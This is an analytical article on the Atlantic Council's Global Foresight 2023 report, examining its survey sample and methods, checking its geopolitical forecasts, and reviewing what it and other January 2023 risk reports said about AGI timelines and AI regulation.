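# The Atlantic Council's Global Foresight 2023 report and what it said about artificial intelligence

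## What is Global Foresight 2023, and who answered its survey?

The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2023* is a report on how world affairs might change over the following year and decade. The Council, a think tank in Washington, D.C., published it online in December 2022 and January 2023 and as a PDF in May 2023. It combines a survey of 167 strategists and foresight practitioners about the world in 2033, a list of 23 risks and opportunities for 2023, and six short essays on trends that the Council's staff thought others were overlooking.

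Most of the report concerns war, nuclear weapons, democracy and climate, and only a small part concerns artificial intelligence (AI). The Council asked its respondents whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described as computers and machines "exhibiting human-like intelligence and creativity", would exist by 2033. It did not ask them whether such machines would be dangerous. The report's material on the long-term future of AI is mostly the opinion of these 167 people, so its reliability depends on who they were and how the Council questioned them.

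### The Atlantic Council and strategic foresight

The Atlantic Council began in 1961 as a platform for Atlanticists, people who wanted close ties between the United States and its allies across the Atlantic. For its sixtieth anniversary, it described its role as advocating constructive US leadership in the world alongside friends and allies. The Council is nonpartisan in American politics but supports American power, and this affects what it counts as a danger. Its risks for 2023 include a loss of US influence in Latin America and a faster move away from the dollar.

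The report comes from the Council's Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. The Council relaunched its international security programme in 2012 under the name of Brent Scowcroft, a general who chaired the Council and twice served as US national security adviser. According to the Atlantic Council's *Announcement to advance Scowcroft’s legacy as a national security strategist* (2021), the center merged its foresight and strategy teams in August 2021. Mathew Burrows, who had been the principal drafter of the US National Intelligence Council's long-range outlook *Global Trends 2030*, became director for foresight in the merged team. The first Global Foresight report appeared online four months after the merger.

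Strategic foresight is the practice of preparing for several possible futures rather than predicting one. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2022* (2022), Burrows and his colleague Anca Agachi wrote that they wanted to identify the factors that could change the world's course, so that strategists could plan for more than one outcome. They did not intend "to predict what's coming next". Peter Engelke, who wrote the introductions to both early editions, similarly wrote in the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036*, the 2026 edition, that foresight practitioners believe nobody can predict the future, and that a foresight report should above all provoke thought.

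The Council has not always kept to this. The Atlantic Council's *Foresight, Strategy, and Risks Initiative* described foresight on its web page as a practice that "maps, assesses and forecasts" trends. The web page for *Global Foresight 2023* (2023) carried the line "The authoritative forecast for the year ahead—and beyond". In a press release for the survey, the Atlantic Council (2023) announced a "forecast of what the world will look like in 2033". Since the Council presented the survey to the public as a forecast, it seems fair to test it as one.

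### Three parts and their authors

The three parts have different authors and rest on different methods. The online dates below come from the Atlantic Council's own list of publications.

| Part | Authors | Online |
|---|---|---|
| One-year list: 12 risks and 11 opportunities for 2023 | Heads of the Council's sixteen programmes and centers | 23 December 2022 |
| Ten-year survey: the world in 2033 | Mary Kate Aylward, Peter Engelke, Uri Friedman and Paul Kielstra | 9 January 2023 |
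| Six "snow leopards" | Danielle Miller, Anca Agachi, Imran Bayoumi and Caroline Multerer | 20 January 2023 |

(In the PDF, the Council dates the one-year list to January 2023. Its press release of 23 December, in which the Atlantic Council (2022) announced the list as out that day, settles the matter.)

Each entry in the one-year list carries the byline of a programme head, who wrote about his or her own field and personally rated how probable the event was. For the ten-year survey, many people answered anonymously and the authors tallied the responses. Of the four authors, Aylward and Friedman were editors at the Council and Engelke was its foresight specialist. Kielstra, a freelance analyst, was the only one whose biography mentions drafting and analysing large surveys.

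The report uses "snow leopard" to mean a known but underappreciated trend that could have large effects. Younger staff at the Scowcroft Center chose the six snow leopards without assigning them probabilities, and Bayoumi wrote three of them. The Atlantic Council's online version, *Six ‘snow leopards’ to watch for in 2023* (2023), describes them as "not predictions, but rather prompts".

The survey was new in this edition, the second in the series. For the first edition's ten-year outlook, Burrows and Agachi had presented ten trends and three scenarios for 2030: a second Cold War, a world transformed by climate shocks, and a democratic revival. The Council replaced the scenarios with a poll in the second edition and has run one every year since, so Engelke called the poll in the 2026 edition, the fifth in the series, the "fourth annual survey". The change brought in opinions from outside the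 Council. It also turned the ten-year outlook from stories that readers didn't have to believe into percentages that are easy to quote as predictions.

### Who the 167 respondents were

Global Foresight 2023 described its respondents as "leading global strategists and foresight practitioners". One hundred, or roughly 60 percent, were US citizens. The rest came from 29 other countries, and the largest groups were the British (14), the Swedes (8) and the South Africans (6). According to the citizenship table in the appendix, about 45 respondents were Europeans and about two dozen came from outside the US and Europe. The table adds up to 169 respondents, not 167, so it contains a small error.

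None of the 167 respondents gave Russia, China, Taiwan, Iran or India as a sole or primary nationality. The Council asked them whether Russia would break up, whether China would attack Taiwan and whether Iran would get nuclear weapons, so the answers are outsiders' views of those countries, mostly from people living in the United States (102 of the 167).

Men made up 74.8 percent of respondents. Thirteen people, just under 8 percent, were between 22 and 35, and none were younger. The rest were split almost evenly among the age bands of 36 to 50, 51 to 65, and 66 and over. Twenty-six percent worked in the private sector, 21 percent in academic or educational institutions, 19 percent for nonprofits and 16 percent in government, while 13 percent were independent consultants or freelancers. The private sector's share was ten points larger than government's, though the Council described the spread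 across the first four groups as even in its press release.

Global Foresight 2023 acknowledged that its respondents were heavily male and promised to work on this in later surveys. Three years later, the Council still reported that roughly three-quarters of its 447 respondents were men.

### How the questions worked

For some questions, respondents chose one answer from a list, such as the field in which global cooperation would grow most. For others, they could choose several, such as the countries that would have nuclear weapons within ten years. The Council also asked open-ended questions, including which democracy was most likely to turn autocratic.

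The survey also included an open-ended question about the biggest global risks that were receiving too little attention. Global Foresight 2023 reports only that 10 percent mentioned nuclear proliferation or a war with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. The appendix, titled "Full results", omits the question, so readers can't tell how many respondents, if any, wrote down AI.

For technology and climate, the Council mostly used statements about "the most likely conditions by 2033". Respondents could strongly agree, somewhat agree, somewhat disagree, strongly disagree or say they did not know. The *agreement share* is the percentage of those answering who somewhat or strongly agreed. It is not the probability that the statement will come true. If every respondent thought an event 60 percent likely and therefore ticked "somewhat agree", the agreement share would be 100 percent,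 but the group's probability would still be 60 percent. The Council never asked the 167 respondents for probabilities, so readers can't work them out from the results.

All 167 respondents gave their background details, but only 133 to 151 answered any given question about the future. The question about which country would become a failed state had the fewest answers, at 133. The technology statements each had 141 or 142, so about 25 people had left the survey or skipped the item. Global Foresight 2023 does not explain the gaps. It calculates each percentage from the people who answered that question and counts "don't know" as an answer.

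It is also safer to quote the survey from the appendix than from the charts in the main text. In the PDF's main text, the results on a Chinese attack on Taiwan appear under the question about a war between Russia and NATO, the Western military alliance. A reader could wrongly conclude that 70 percent of respondents expected a Russia-NATO war, when 23 percent did. The appendix puts both charts under the correct questions.

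### What such a sample can show

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, distinguishes probability samples from nonprobability samples. In a probability sample, researchers pick people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as all residential addresses (AAPOR 2022). In a nonprobability sample, people opt in or researchers recruit them through social media or personal networks.

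The ten-year survey used a nonprobability sample, since there is no list of the world's strategists to draw names from. *Global Foresight 2023* does not explain how respondents were found or how many people were invited. Respondents to later editions, including the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), came from the Council's own networks, and those surveyed in 2022 very probably did too.

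The usual margin of error therefore does not apply to this survey. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the 95 percent margin is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or roughly 8 percentage points with 141 people and *p* near one half. But the formula measures how much random selection can change a result, and the Council did not select respondents randomly. Gallup, the polling company, makes the same point about opt-in web panels: the calculation requires each person's chance of being in the sample, which nobody knows. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quoted AAPOR as calling a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading".

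AAPOR has allowed an exception since 2015, according to its later guidance, AAPOR (2016). Researchers may report the precision of a nonprobability sample if they describe in detail the statistical model behind the figure and how they checked its assumptions. The Council published no such model, so it was right not to publish a margin of error. The survey is evidence of what a well-connected and mostly American group believed in late 2022, but not of what strategists in general believed, and collecting more answers from the same networks would not change that.

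Comparisons among the respondents are more reliable, since they don't require the group to represent anyone else. Respondents who expected Iran to get nuclear weapons were far more likely than the others to expect the same of Saudi Arabia (41 percent against 15), which shows something about how these people reasoned. But subgroups quickly become small. Global Foresight 2023 says that among government employees the expectation of a Chinese attack on Taiwan rose "to near certainty", with 88 percent agreeing, 8 percent disagreeing and 4 percent not knowing. Those figures fit a group of 25 people, of whom 22 agreed, two disagreed and one did not know, so inviting two or three different people could have changed the finding.

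Global Foresight 2023 generally does not treat respondents from outside the United States and Europe as a category, because they were "too diverse to characterize and too few to rely on statistically". But the same passage reports that over half of them were pessimists about American power, which is a statement about a dozen or so people.

For the questions about AI, the larger problem is the respondents' expertise. The Council asked them five things about themselves: citizenship, country of residence, type of employer, gender and age. It did not ask for their field or require any knowledge of AI. According to the press release, the respondents assess "geopolitics, economics, and the future of global affairs for a living". Some may have known machine learning well, but nobody can pick out their answers or check whether they differed from the rest. The survey's result on AGI can therefore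 only be read as the view of foreign-policy and foresight professionals, most of whom were answering outside their field.

### The survey and the release of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to large language models, on 30 November 2022. The public record does not show whether the 167 respondents answered the survey before or after that date, which would affect how their views on AI should be read. The Council's press release dates the survey to "late 2022", and its results page dates it to the fall of 2022, which by the calendar ran until 21 December. The Council did not give the exact dates of data collection, although AAPOR's template for survey reports, the *AAPOR Required Disclosure Elements*, has a line for them.

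The dates of later surveys only hint at when this one took place. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues report in *Welcome to 2034* that the following year's survey took place in November, and the one for the 2026 edition ran through November and December 2025. A similar calendar in 2022 would have put the fieldwork either just before ChatGPT's release or across it. It would be wrong to treat the answers as either a record of opinion before ChatGPT or a reaction to it. The Council put the results online on 9 January 2023, forty days after the release, so no respondent had known ChatGPT for as long as six weeks, and many may never have seen it.

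## Which dangers did the report expect?

The Atlantic Council asked its 167 respondents whether events it had chosen, such as a Chinese attack on Taiwan, would happen by 2033. It didn't ask them to rank global risks, so *Global Foresight 2023* can't show whether they worried more about AI than about nuclear war.

The open-ended question about neglected risks came closest to ranking the dangers. The Atlantic Council published only one figure from it, 10 percent for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, so AI's share is unknown.

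Other surveys do compare dangers with one another. Every November, the Council on Foreign Relations asks foreign-policy experts how likely thirty violent conflicts are to break out or escalate, according to its *Great Power Conflict and Development of Nuclear Weapons*. For 2023, the experts worried most about Taiwan, Ukraine and Russia, and the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. A year later, the Atlantic Council added a question to its own survey about the single biggest threat to global prosperity. Aylward and colleagues reported that 37 percent chose climate change and 25 percent chose war between major powers. By the 2026 edition the order had reversed, with war at 30 percent and climate change at 17.

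### What respondents expected by 2033

The main results of the ten-year survey outside technology were as follows.

| Event by 2033 | Share expecting it | Form of the question |
|---|---|---|
| At least one economic crisis on the scale of 2008–09 | 95% | None, one, or two or more |
| A Chinese attempt to retake Taiwan by force | 70% | Agree or disagree |
| Iran has nuclear weapons | 68% | Tick countries on a list |
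| At least one pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 | 65% | None, one, or two or more |
| Russia becomes a failed state or breaks up | 46% | Two questions combined |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 31% | Tick actors on a list |
| Russia and NATO fight each other directly | 23% | Agree or disagree |

These shares combine strong and weak agreement, and none of them is a probability. Only 12 percent of respondents strongly agreed that China would attack Taiwan, while 58 percent somewhat agreed.

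The Russian result drew the most attention, and the Council slightly overstated it. Forty percent of respondents expected Russia to break up. Asked separately which country was most likely to become a failed state, 21 percent named Russia. The Council combined the two groups and wrote that 46 percent "expect" Russia to fail or break up. But someone can consider Russia the most likely country to fail without expecting it to. About six of the 46 points come from people who named Russia only on the failed-state question, so 40 percent is the safer figure to quote.

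Fortune (2023) went further than the survey, reporting that nearly half of top experts expected Russia to fail or break up "due to economic collapse and social upheaval". The Council's question gave revolution, civil war and political disintegration as examples of how a country might break up, but did not ask about economic collapse.

Global Foresight 2023 gave more caveats about the two largest figures on crises. Respondents had just lived through a pandemic and remembered the 2008 crash, and the report said their answers "might reflect recency bias", the tendency to expect more of what has happened recently. It also noted that five global recessions between 1908 and 1946 reduced world output per person by more than the 2008–09 crisis did, which it gave as a reason to take the answers seriously.

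That is about 1.3 such recessions per decade. If they occurred at random at the same rate, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 1 − e^(−1.3), or roughly 73 percent. A respondent who believed this could reasonably have answered "one" or "two or more", so a share of 95 percent does not by itself show overconfidence. The weakness of this estimate is the period it uses, which included two world wars and the Great Depression. The calmer decades after 1945 would give a much lower chance.

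Some answers also fit together poorly. Of those who expected China to use force against Taiwan, 22 percent thought that the US and Chinese economies would become more interdependent by 2033. Many people probably answered the questions one at a time, although both outcomes are possible. Other answers make more sense together. Of those who expected an attack on Taiwan, 22 percent thought that South Korea would get nuclear weapons, compared with 13 percent of those who expected no attack.

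The respondents were cautious about slower changes. Only 35 percent agreed that greenhouse-gas emissions would have peaked and begun to fall by 2033. More expected the number of democracies to shrink (37 percent) than to grow (29 percent), but hardly anyone expected a large change either way. Eighty-two percent thought NATO would largely or entirely keep its current form.

### How quickly the answers moved

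It is too early to judge most of these forecasts because their deadline is at least six years away. But the Council has asked several of the same questions every year, and the answers have changed considerably.

| Share expecting the event within ten years | Late 2022 | November 2023 | Late 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China tries to take Taiwan by force | 70% | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Russia breaks up | 40% | 35% | 30% | 36% |
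| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon | 31% | 37% | 48% | 22% |
| Number of respondents | 167 | 288 | 357 | 447 |

(The nuclear row is only roughly comparable. In 2022, 11 percent chose "don't know", and the later results leave no room for such an answer.)

The 2023 edition reported its Taiwan result under the heading "Expect a Chinese military offensive against Taiwan". A year later, only half of respondents expected one, a fall of twenty points. The two surveys asked about ten-year periods that overlap by nine years, so the fall needs some explanation. Aylward and colleagues suggested that experts had reassessed China after watching Russia struggle in Ukraine and China's economy falter. The share of "don't know" answers also rose. Part of the change may come from asking different people, since the Council did not survey a fixed panel.

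By late 2025 the figure was back at 70 percent, but more respondents strongly agreed than in 2022. In the 2026 edition, the Atlantic Council reported that share at 21 percent, up nine points.

In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, who commanded the Wagner Group of mercenaries, marched on Moscow. This was arguably the closest Russia had come to the upheaval respondents had in mind, yet in the next survey a smaller share expected the country to break up, and the share naming it as the state most likely to fail dropped from 21 to 11 percent. The analysis site Re: Russia attributed the change to a steadier front line in Ukraine and the limited effect of sanctions. It added that such surveys show how concerns change but "do not reveal the future", which seems right.

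The share expecting a nuclear Iran was steadier, rising from 68 percent in 2022 to 73 percent in 2023 and staying just under three-quarters in 2024. In the summer of 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear programme. In the next survey, 66 percent of those who expected any new nuclear state named Iran, or about 56 percent of all respondents.

Published criticism of these forecasts is scarce, but the Council's own experts have offered some. In *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025), John Herbst, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, remarked that survey respondents "are not seers". In the 2026 edition, 58 percent of respondents expected China to be the top economic power within a decade. Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin of the Council's GeoEconomics Center replied that these respondents were "very likely wrong". They calculated that, at 2025 growth rates, China's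 economy would not overtake the American one until 2041.

*How “the Blob” Gaslighted Itself* (Storyev, 2026) makes a wider complaint about forecasts of Russian collapse, pointing out that *The Atlantic* declared Russia "finished" on its cover in May 2001 and that experts echoed the claim for over two decades. This long run of failed predictions is a good reason to start from a probability of collapse well below one half, though it doesn't prove that the next prediction will fail.

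### The one-year list and its ratings

For 2023 itself, the Council offered forecasts with ratings attached. (Apart from the one on algorithms, the unrated snow leopards concern companies leaving China pre-emptively, batteries built into car frames, a labour movement among platform workers, geoengineering, and a reconciliation between Japan and South Korea.)

The Atlantic Council's *The top 23 risks and opportunities for 2023* rates the likelihood of each entry from "low" to "high". The Council defined only "medium", which means a 50/50 chance that the event will happen within the year. It said it included many unlikely events because they would matter so much if they happened.

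The ratings are graphics on the original web page, so they are missing from copies of the text. Diplomatizzando's *Atlantic Council* (2022), a Brazilian blog post from the day the Council released the list, transcribes them in full. It shows three "high" ratings, one "medium-high", ten "medium", six "low-medium" and three "low".

The transcription agrees with the Atlantic Council's press release, in which the Council gave a nuclear Iran "a high likelihood" and called Venezuelan oil "highly likely". Both have a "high" in the transcription. The Council also considered a Ukrainian victory (medium) more likely than the allies giving up on Ukraine (low).

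The few percentages in the entries are also consistent with the labels. Herbst put the chance of the allies giving up at under 10 percent, and the chance of Vladimir Putin leaving power at up to 25 percent, which the transcription shows as "low-medium". Lipsky estimated about a 15 percent chance of a faster move away from the dollar, also "low-medium". So "low" seems to mean less than 10 percent, and "low-medium" about 15 to 25 percent. No entry gives a number for "high".

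The press release was less consistent in its wording. It described a faster move away from the dollar as having "a considerable chance" of happening, which is too strong a phrase for 15 percent.

### Checking the forecasts for 2023

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if events given a 50 percent chance happen about half the time, events given a 10 percent chance about a tenth of the time, and so on. If the forecaster was well calibrated, about five of the ten "medium" entries should have happened.

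Even a perfect forecaster would often miss that number by chance, so ten entries are enough to identify only a very bad one. If the ten events were independent, the number happening would follow a binomial distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.6. The total would fall between two and eight about 98 percent of the time. But the events were not independent, because at least four of them (a Ukrainian victory, Turkey's role in the Black Sea, a more powerful European Union and the EU's expansion) depended partly on the war in Ukraine.

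The larger difficulty is deciding what happened. Six entries show the range.

| Forecast for 2023 | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Iran becomes a nuclear-weapons power | High | Did not happen |
| Venezuelan oil comes online and relieves energy markets | High | No verdict possible |
| Ukraine wins the war | Medium | Did not happen |
| The EU starts acting like a great power | Medium | Depends on the test |
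| Putin loses abroad and at home | Low-medium | Did not happen |
| The US and its allies give up on Ukraine | Low | Did not happen |

The clearest failure is the forecast about Iran. Matthew Kroenig, who headed the Scowcroft Center, wrote that Iran was "very likely" to become a de facto nuclear-weapons state in 2023. By this he meant that it would have enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb. He did not expect a nuclear test or a warhead on a missile that year. Iran's "dash time", the time it would need to make that much uranium, was already down to a few weeks, and he expected it to reach zero soon. But in early 2025, in *Welcome to 2035*, Kroenig still measured the dash time in weeks, and Aylward and colleagues described Iran as a threshold state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. A good forecaster can get one forecast rated "high" in probability wrong, but Kroenig had stated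 this one firmly, writing that people would look back on 2023 as the year the effort to stop Iran failed.

Kroenig also wrote the entry on a Ukrainian victory, which was rated a coin toss. But he called victory in 2023 "a big if", which sounds like less than 50 percent. The war continued through 2023. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, reported that Russian forces were still advancing in the first five months of 2026, though far more slowly than a year before.

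Herbst's two forecasts came out better. He gave a chance of up to 25 percent that Putin would lose power and under 10 percent that the United States would stop supporting Ukraine. Putin stayed in power and announced in December 2023 that he would run again, and the United States kept supporting Ukraine. Both outcomes fit the forecasts, but two events are too few to show forecasting skill.

The prediction about Venezuelan oil can't be scored. Jason Marczak, the Council's Latin America director, wrote that with the right investments the world could have a significant new source of supply "in the span of a couple years". He named no quantity of oil and no effect on prices, so readers could disagree about whether a modest increase in exports counted as success. His time frame also ran past the end of the year that the rating was supposed to cover.

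The EU entry's test, by contrast, was too easy to pass. Jörn Fleck, who runs the Council's Europe Center, wrote that continued EU military aid to Ukraine would indicate a shift towards a more geopolitical union. The aid continued, so the forecast came true by his test. But continuing an existing policy is weak evidence of "acting like a great power", and in the 2026 edition Fleck warned that European sovereignty could remain "little more than an aspiration".

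The other "medium" entries are similarly vague. Global Foresight 2023 did not specify how many defaults make a "wave", or how much territory jihadists would have to hold to complete a "terrorist bridge" across Africa. The entry on adaptation to climate change is an exception, because Kathy Baughman McLeod specified that such spending would more than double, to a quarter of all climate finance. Most of the others have no comparable threshold, so nobody can count how many of the ten happened or check the list's calibration.

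Clearer wording and a public review at the end of the year would have helped. Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, publishes a similar list each January. Its president, Ian Bremmer, reviewed each of the firm's ten risks for 2023 in GZERO Media's *Hold us accountable*. The first was that the war in Ukraine would be no closer to a resolution, a forecast that readers could check a year later.

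## What did the report say about artificial intelligence and other new technology?

In *Global Foresight 2023*, AI is the subject of one survey question, on AGI, and one of the six snow leopards, on regulating algorithms. None of the 23 entries in the one-year list mentions AI, although the Council published that list just over three weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

### The AGI question and its result

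The Atlantic Council asked respondents whether they agreed that AGI, meaning "computers and machines exhibiting human-like intelligence and creativity", would exist by 2033. Of the 141 people who answered, 15 percent strongly agreed and 43 percent somewhat agreed. Nineteen percent somewhat disagreed, 12 percent strongly disagreed and 11 percent did not know.

Global Foresight 2023 gives 57 percent in its main text as the lowest agreement share for the new technologies. This must be the AGI result, although the shares who strongly agreed (15 percent) and somewhat agreed (43 percent) add up to 58. Taken together, the published figures fit only one set of whole numbers: 21 people strongly agreed, 60 somewhat agreed, 16 did not know, 27 somewhat disagreed and 17 strongly disagreed. The 15 and 43 were both rounded up, but the 81 people who agreed are 57.4 percent of the 141, so 57 is the better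 figure to quote.

The 81 people who expected AGI by 2033 were a majority of those who answered the question but only 49 percent of all 167 respondents, because 26 people gave no answer. Their share rises to 65 percent (81 of 125) if the "don't know" answers are also excluded. Strong opinions were nearly balanced, with 21 people strongly agreeing and 17 strongly disagreeing.

Global Foresight 2023 mentions AGI under the ninth of its ten "biggest findings", on the dangers facing democracies, rather than as a headline result. It groups AGI with quantum computers and self-driving cars. The main text gives only a range for the three technologies, "between 57 percent and 68 percent", and the specific figure for AGI is in the appendix.

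### AGI beside the other technologies

The Council put six statements about technology and climate to its respondents in the same form.

| Statement about 2033 | Strongly agree | All who agree | Don't know | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 vehicles are on the roads of at least one country | 24% | 68% | 6% | 25% |
| Quantum computers faster for everyday uses are on the market | 20% | 62% | 15% | 23% |
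| AGI exists | 15% | 57% | 11% | 31% |
| Large-scale geoengineering has begun | 8% | 39% | 26% | 35% |
| Greenhouse-gas emissions have peaked and begun to fall | 6% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Humans have landed on Mars and returned | 4% | 23% | 18% | 59% |

The table ranks what respondents expected, not what they feared. They were more likely to expect human-like AI than a fall in global emissions, even though the International Energy Agency had just estimated that carbon-dioxide emissions would peak in 2025.

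The statements also differed in what would make them true. AGI only had to exist, so a single machine in a laboratory would be enough. The vehicles had to be on public roads, which requires regulators to allow them, and the quantum computers had to be on sale. The smallest share of respondents agreed with the AGI statement, even though its condition was the easiest to meet in this respect, which suggests that they considered AGI the hardest of the three to build.

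Self-driving cars have made visible progress since the survey, but they have not reached Level 5, the level in the question. Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself without human help, but only in certain places or conditions, while a Level 5 vehicle can do so everywhere. Waymo's driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they are Level 4 because they stay within mapped service areas. A respondent who had robotaxis in mind could reasonably feel that they were right, although the statement has not come true.

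The statement about quantum computing will probably prove false as the Council worded it, because it required an advantage in "everyday, practical applications". Companies already sell quantum computers and rent out time on them. But physicists expect the machines to beat ordinary computers on particular problems, such as simulating molecules or factoring large numbers, and have no comparable reason to expect faster spreadsheets or web browsing. Sixty-two percent of respondents agreed with the statement, though perhaps many of them meant that quantum computing would become important.

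Geoengineering drew by far the most "don't know" answers, which may be partly because the term has more than one meaning. The survey gave the example of seeding the atmosphere with aerosols, which would reflect some sunlight back into space. Bayoumi, in his snow leopard on the subject, used the term more broadly, writing that geoengineering "is already here" and citing cloud seeding in China and the United Arab Emirates, which is meant to produce rain. By that usage, the survey's statement was arguably close to true already. Bayoumi's main concern was solar geoengineering, which no government is known to have begun on a large scale. He warned that a country might try it alone, before scientists understood the effects on regional weather and before any international rules existed.

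### What the survey asked about technology's effects

Global Foresight 2023 described the answers on AGI, quantum computers and Level 5 vehicles as "optimism about the speed" of development. The word "optimism" is a little misleading, because someone who dreaded human-like AI would have given the same answer as someone who longed for it, provided they both thought it was coming.

Global Foresight 2023 addressed the risks of all three technologies in one general sentence, which said that they promised enormous benefits but would raise challenges for work and income, public health and safety, national security and democratic governance. The report then recommended regulation, standards and international cooperation. It did not say which technology raised which challenge, or distinguish the risks of machines with human-like intelligence from those of driverless cars.

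The Council did ask directly whether social media would be a net positive or a net negative for democracies by 2033. Fifty-three percent chose net negative and 15 percent net positive. Another 14 percent expected a roughly neutral effect, and 18 percent thought that social media would have changed too much to say. Among respondents who expected the number of democracies to shrink, 69 percent chose net negative.

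The Council could have used the same format for AGI by adding a quick follow-up question on whether human-like AI would be good or bad for the world. It would then have measured respondents' concern as well as their expectations.

When asked where global cooperation would grow most over the next ten years, 14 percent of respondents (about 21 people) chose technology governance. It came third, well behind climate change (42 percent) and public health (25 percent) but ahead of food security and nuclear nonproliferation. The question asked where respondents expected cooperation to expand, so the result doesn't necessarily show a lack of interest in governing AI. Someone who wanted rules for AI but expected governments to disagree over them would have picked something else.

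Fifty-four percent of respondents expected the United States to be the world's dominant power in technological innovation in 2033. Only military dominance was expected by more, at 71 percent, while 33 percent expected economic dominance. Global Foresight 2023 doubted that technological dominance could last without economic dominance, since technological power depends largely on a country's ability to turn inventions into business. The Council didn't ask about leadership in AI specifically.

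### The snow leopard on algorithms

The longest discussion of AI in Global Foresight 2023 is "The tightening regulation of algorithms", about a page by Danielle Miller, an assistant director at the Scowcroft Center. An algorithm is a set of instructions for completing a task. Miller focused mostly on those that choose what people see on search engines and social media, and those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The harms she described were biased decisions and the spread of extremist conspiracy theories. She did not discuss AGI or the loss of human control over AI.

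Miller argued that governments had begun to regulate such systems while few people were paying attention. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Members of Congress proposed making social-media platforms liable when content that their algorithms amplified led to violence. China gave users the right to decline algorithmic recommendations, though Miller noted that this law was also part of the country's censorship. New York City restricted the use of AI in hiring and promotion. The most ambitious measure was the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft.

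Miller also gave reasons why regulation might stall. Technology companies would resist it, and courts might strike it down. Policymakers often could not define or classify algorithms clearly. It is also hard to hold anybody accountable, because it is difficult to prove that an algorithm caused someone's behaviour or opinions.

Miller was right about the direction Europe was taking. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the law was published in July 2024, already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028. Miller presented it as an effort to curb algorithmic bias, but it became broader when legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots.

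In 2026, however, the EU postponed a central part of the law. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reported that providers of stand-alone "high-risk" systems had received another 16 months, until 2 December 2027, to comply. These systems include software for screening job applicants and assessing borrowers, so the delay affects the uses Miller wrote about. The providers' duties, such as risk management and human oversight, did not change. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system still took effect on 2 August 2026.

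Legal commentators disagree about how much the revision changed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argued that the EU had merely bought time. She considers the rules for high-risk systems excessive and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Philip Haynes explained in *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the European research project ALFIE, that besides moving dates, the revision simplified the obligations of smaller organisations and widened the restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent. Regulation has tightened a good deal since 2022, but in 2026 the EU was loosening some rules while tightening others.

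Miller's doubts apply better to the United States. The White House blueprint was never binding, and Congress did not pass the liability bill she cited. But New York City began enforcing its hiring law in July 2023, which supports her suggestion that breakthroughs might come below the national level.

### Technology in the one-year list

Three entries in the one-year list are mainly about technology. They cover control of the internet, trade in advanced technology and the supply of skilled workers.

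Graham Brookie, who led the Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, wrote the entry headed "The internet splinters entirely and irrevocably", though he gave a full split in 2023 a low likelihood, and it did not happen. He expected a struggle over the internet's rules rather than a division of its cables and servers, with a "slow roll toward two internets", one built for surveillance and government control and the other at least meant to be free and open. The gradual split has continued, at least in Russia, where the authorities have since slowed down YouTube and restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram.

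Lloyd Whitman, the head of the Council's GeoTech Center, wrote the other two. In his risk entry, he warned that US technology policy towards China could divide the United States from Europe, since European companies might have to choose between the two markets. He also described how the policy could defeat itself:

- Technology companies usually pay for research out of their sales.
- Export controls stop American companies from selling some products to China, which reduces those sales.
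- The companies then have less money for research and for new factories at home, which the US government was trying to encourage through subsidies.

Whitman made a serious argument about computer chips, the hardware on which AI depends, but he did not mention AI. The split he feared did not happen in 2023. The Netherlands, home to the leading maker of chipmaking machines, introduced its own export restrictions that year, broadly in line with American wishes. The Dutch case doesn't settle whether the policy strained relations elsewhere in Europe, but it was probably the most important case.

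Whitman's opportunity was a reform of American visas that would let more foreign graduates in science and engineering stay in the country. He wrote that the chances were "now better than they have ever been", though they could still have been very small. He explained that Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed on the reform but would not separate it from the immigration questions on which they disagreed. He thought that fear of falling behind China might break the deadlock, perhaps through the annual defence bill. Congress passed no such reform in 2023. In September 2025 President Donald Trump instead imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B visa, the main one for skilled workers.

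### AI in two other risk reports of January 2023

The Council's report said almost nothing about AI as a danger, but Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2023*, published on 3 January 2023, did include it. It ranked "Weapons of mass disruption", its entry on AI, third among the year's ten risks, behind Russia and Xi Jinping's concentration of power.

The full entry, Eurasia Group's *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2023), is about generative AI, which produces realistic text, images and video from a short description. The firm's analysts said that ChatGPT had written the entry's title in under five seconds. They expected such tools to make false content so cheap to produce and so plentiful that most citizens could no longer tell fact from fiction. Politicians could run large numbers of human-like bots, autocrats could improve their propaganda and surveillance, and fraudsters could impersonate executives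 and move share prices.

The analysts also predicted that language models would reliably pass the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human in conversation. This comes close to the Council's phrase "human-like intelligence", but the analysts warned about people using convincing machines to deceive other people, not about machines acting on their own.

The firm was less worried than Whitman about the contest over technology. It listed "Tech tit-for-tat" among its "red herrings", the risks it thought others exaggerated. In *The Top 10 Global Risks of 2023*, Bremmer (2023) explained that problems at home would restrain both the United States and China.

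The World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting in Davos, published a very different ranking in *The Global Risks Report 2023* (2023). More than 1,200 experts rated the likely severity of 32 global risks over the next two and ten years. The closest category to AI was "Adverse outcomes of frontier technologies", which also covered biotechnology, quantum computing and several other fields.

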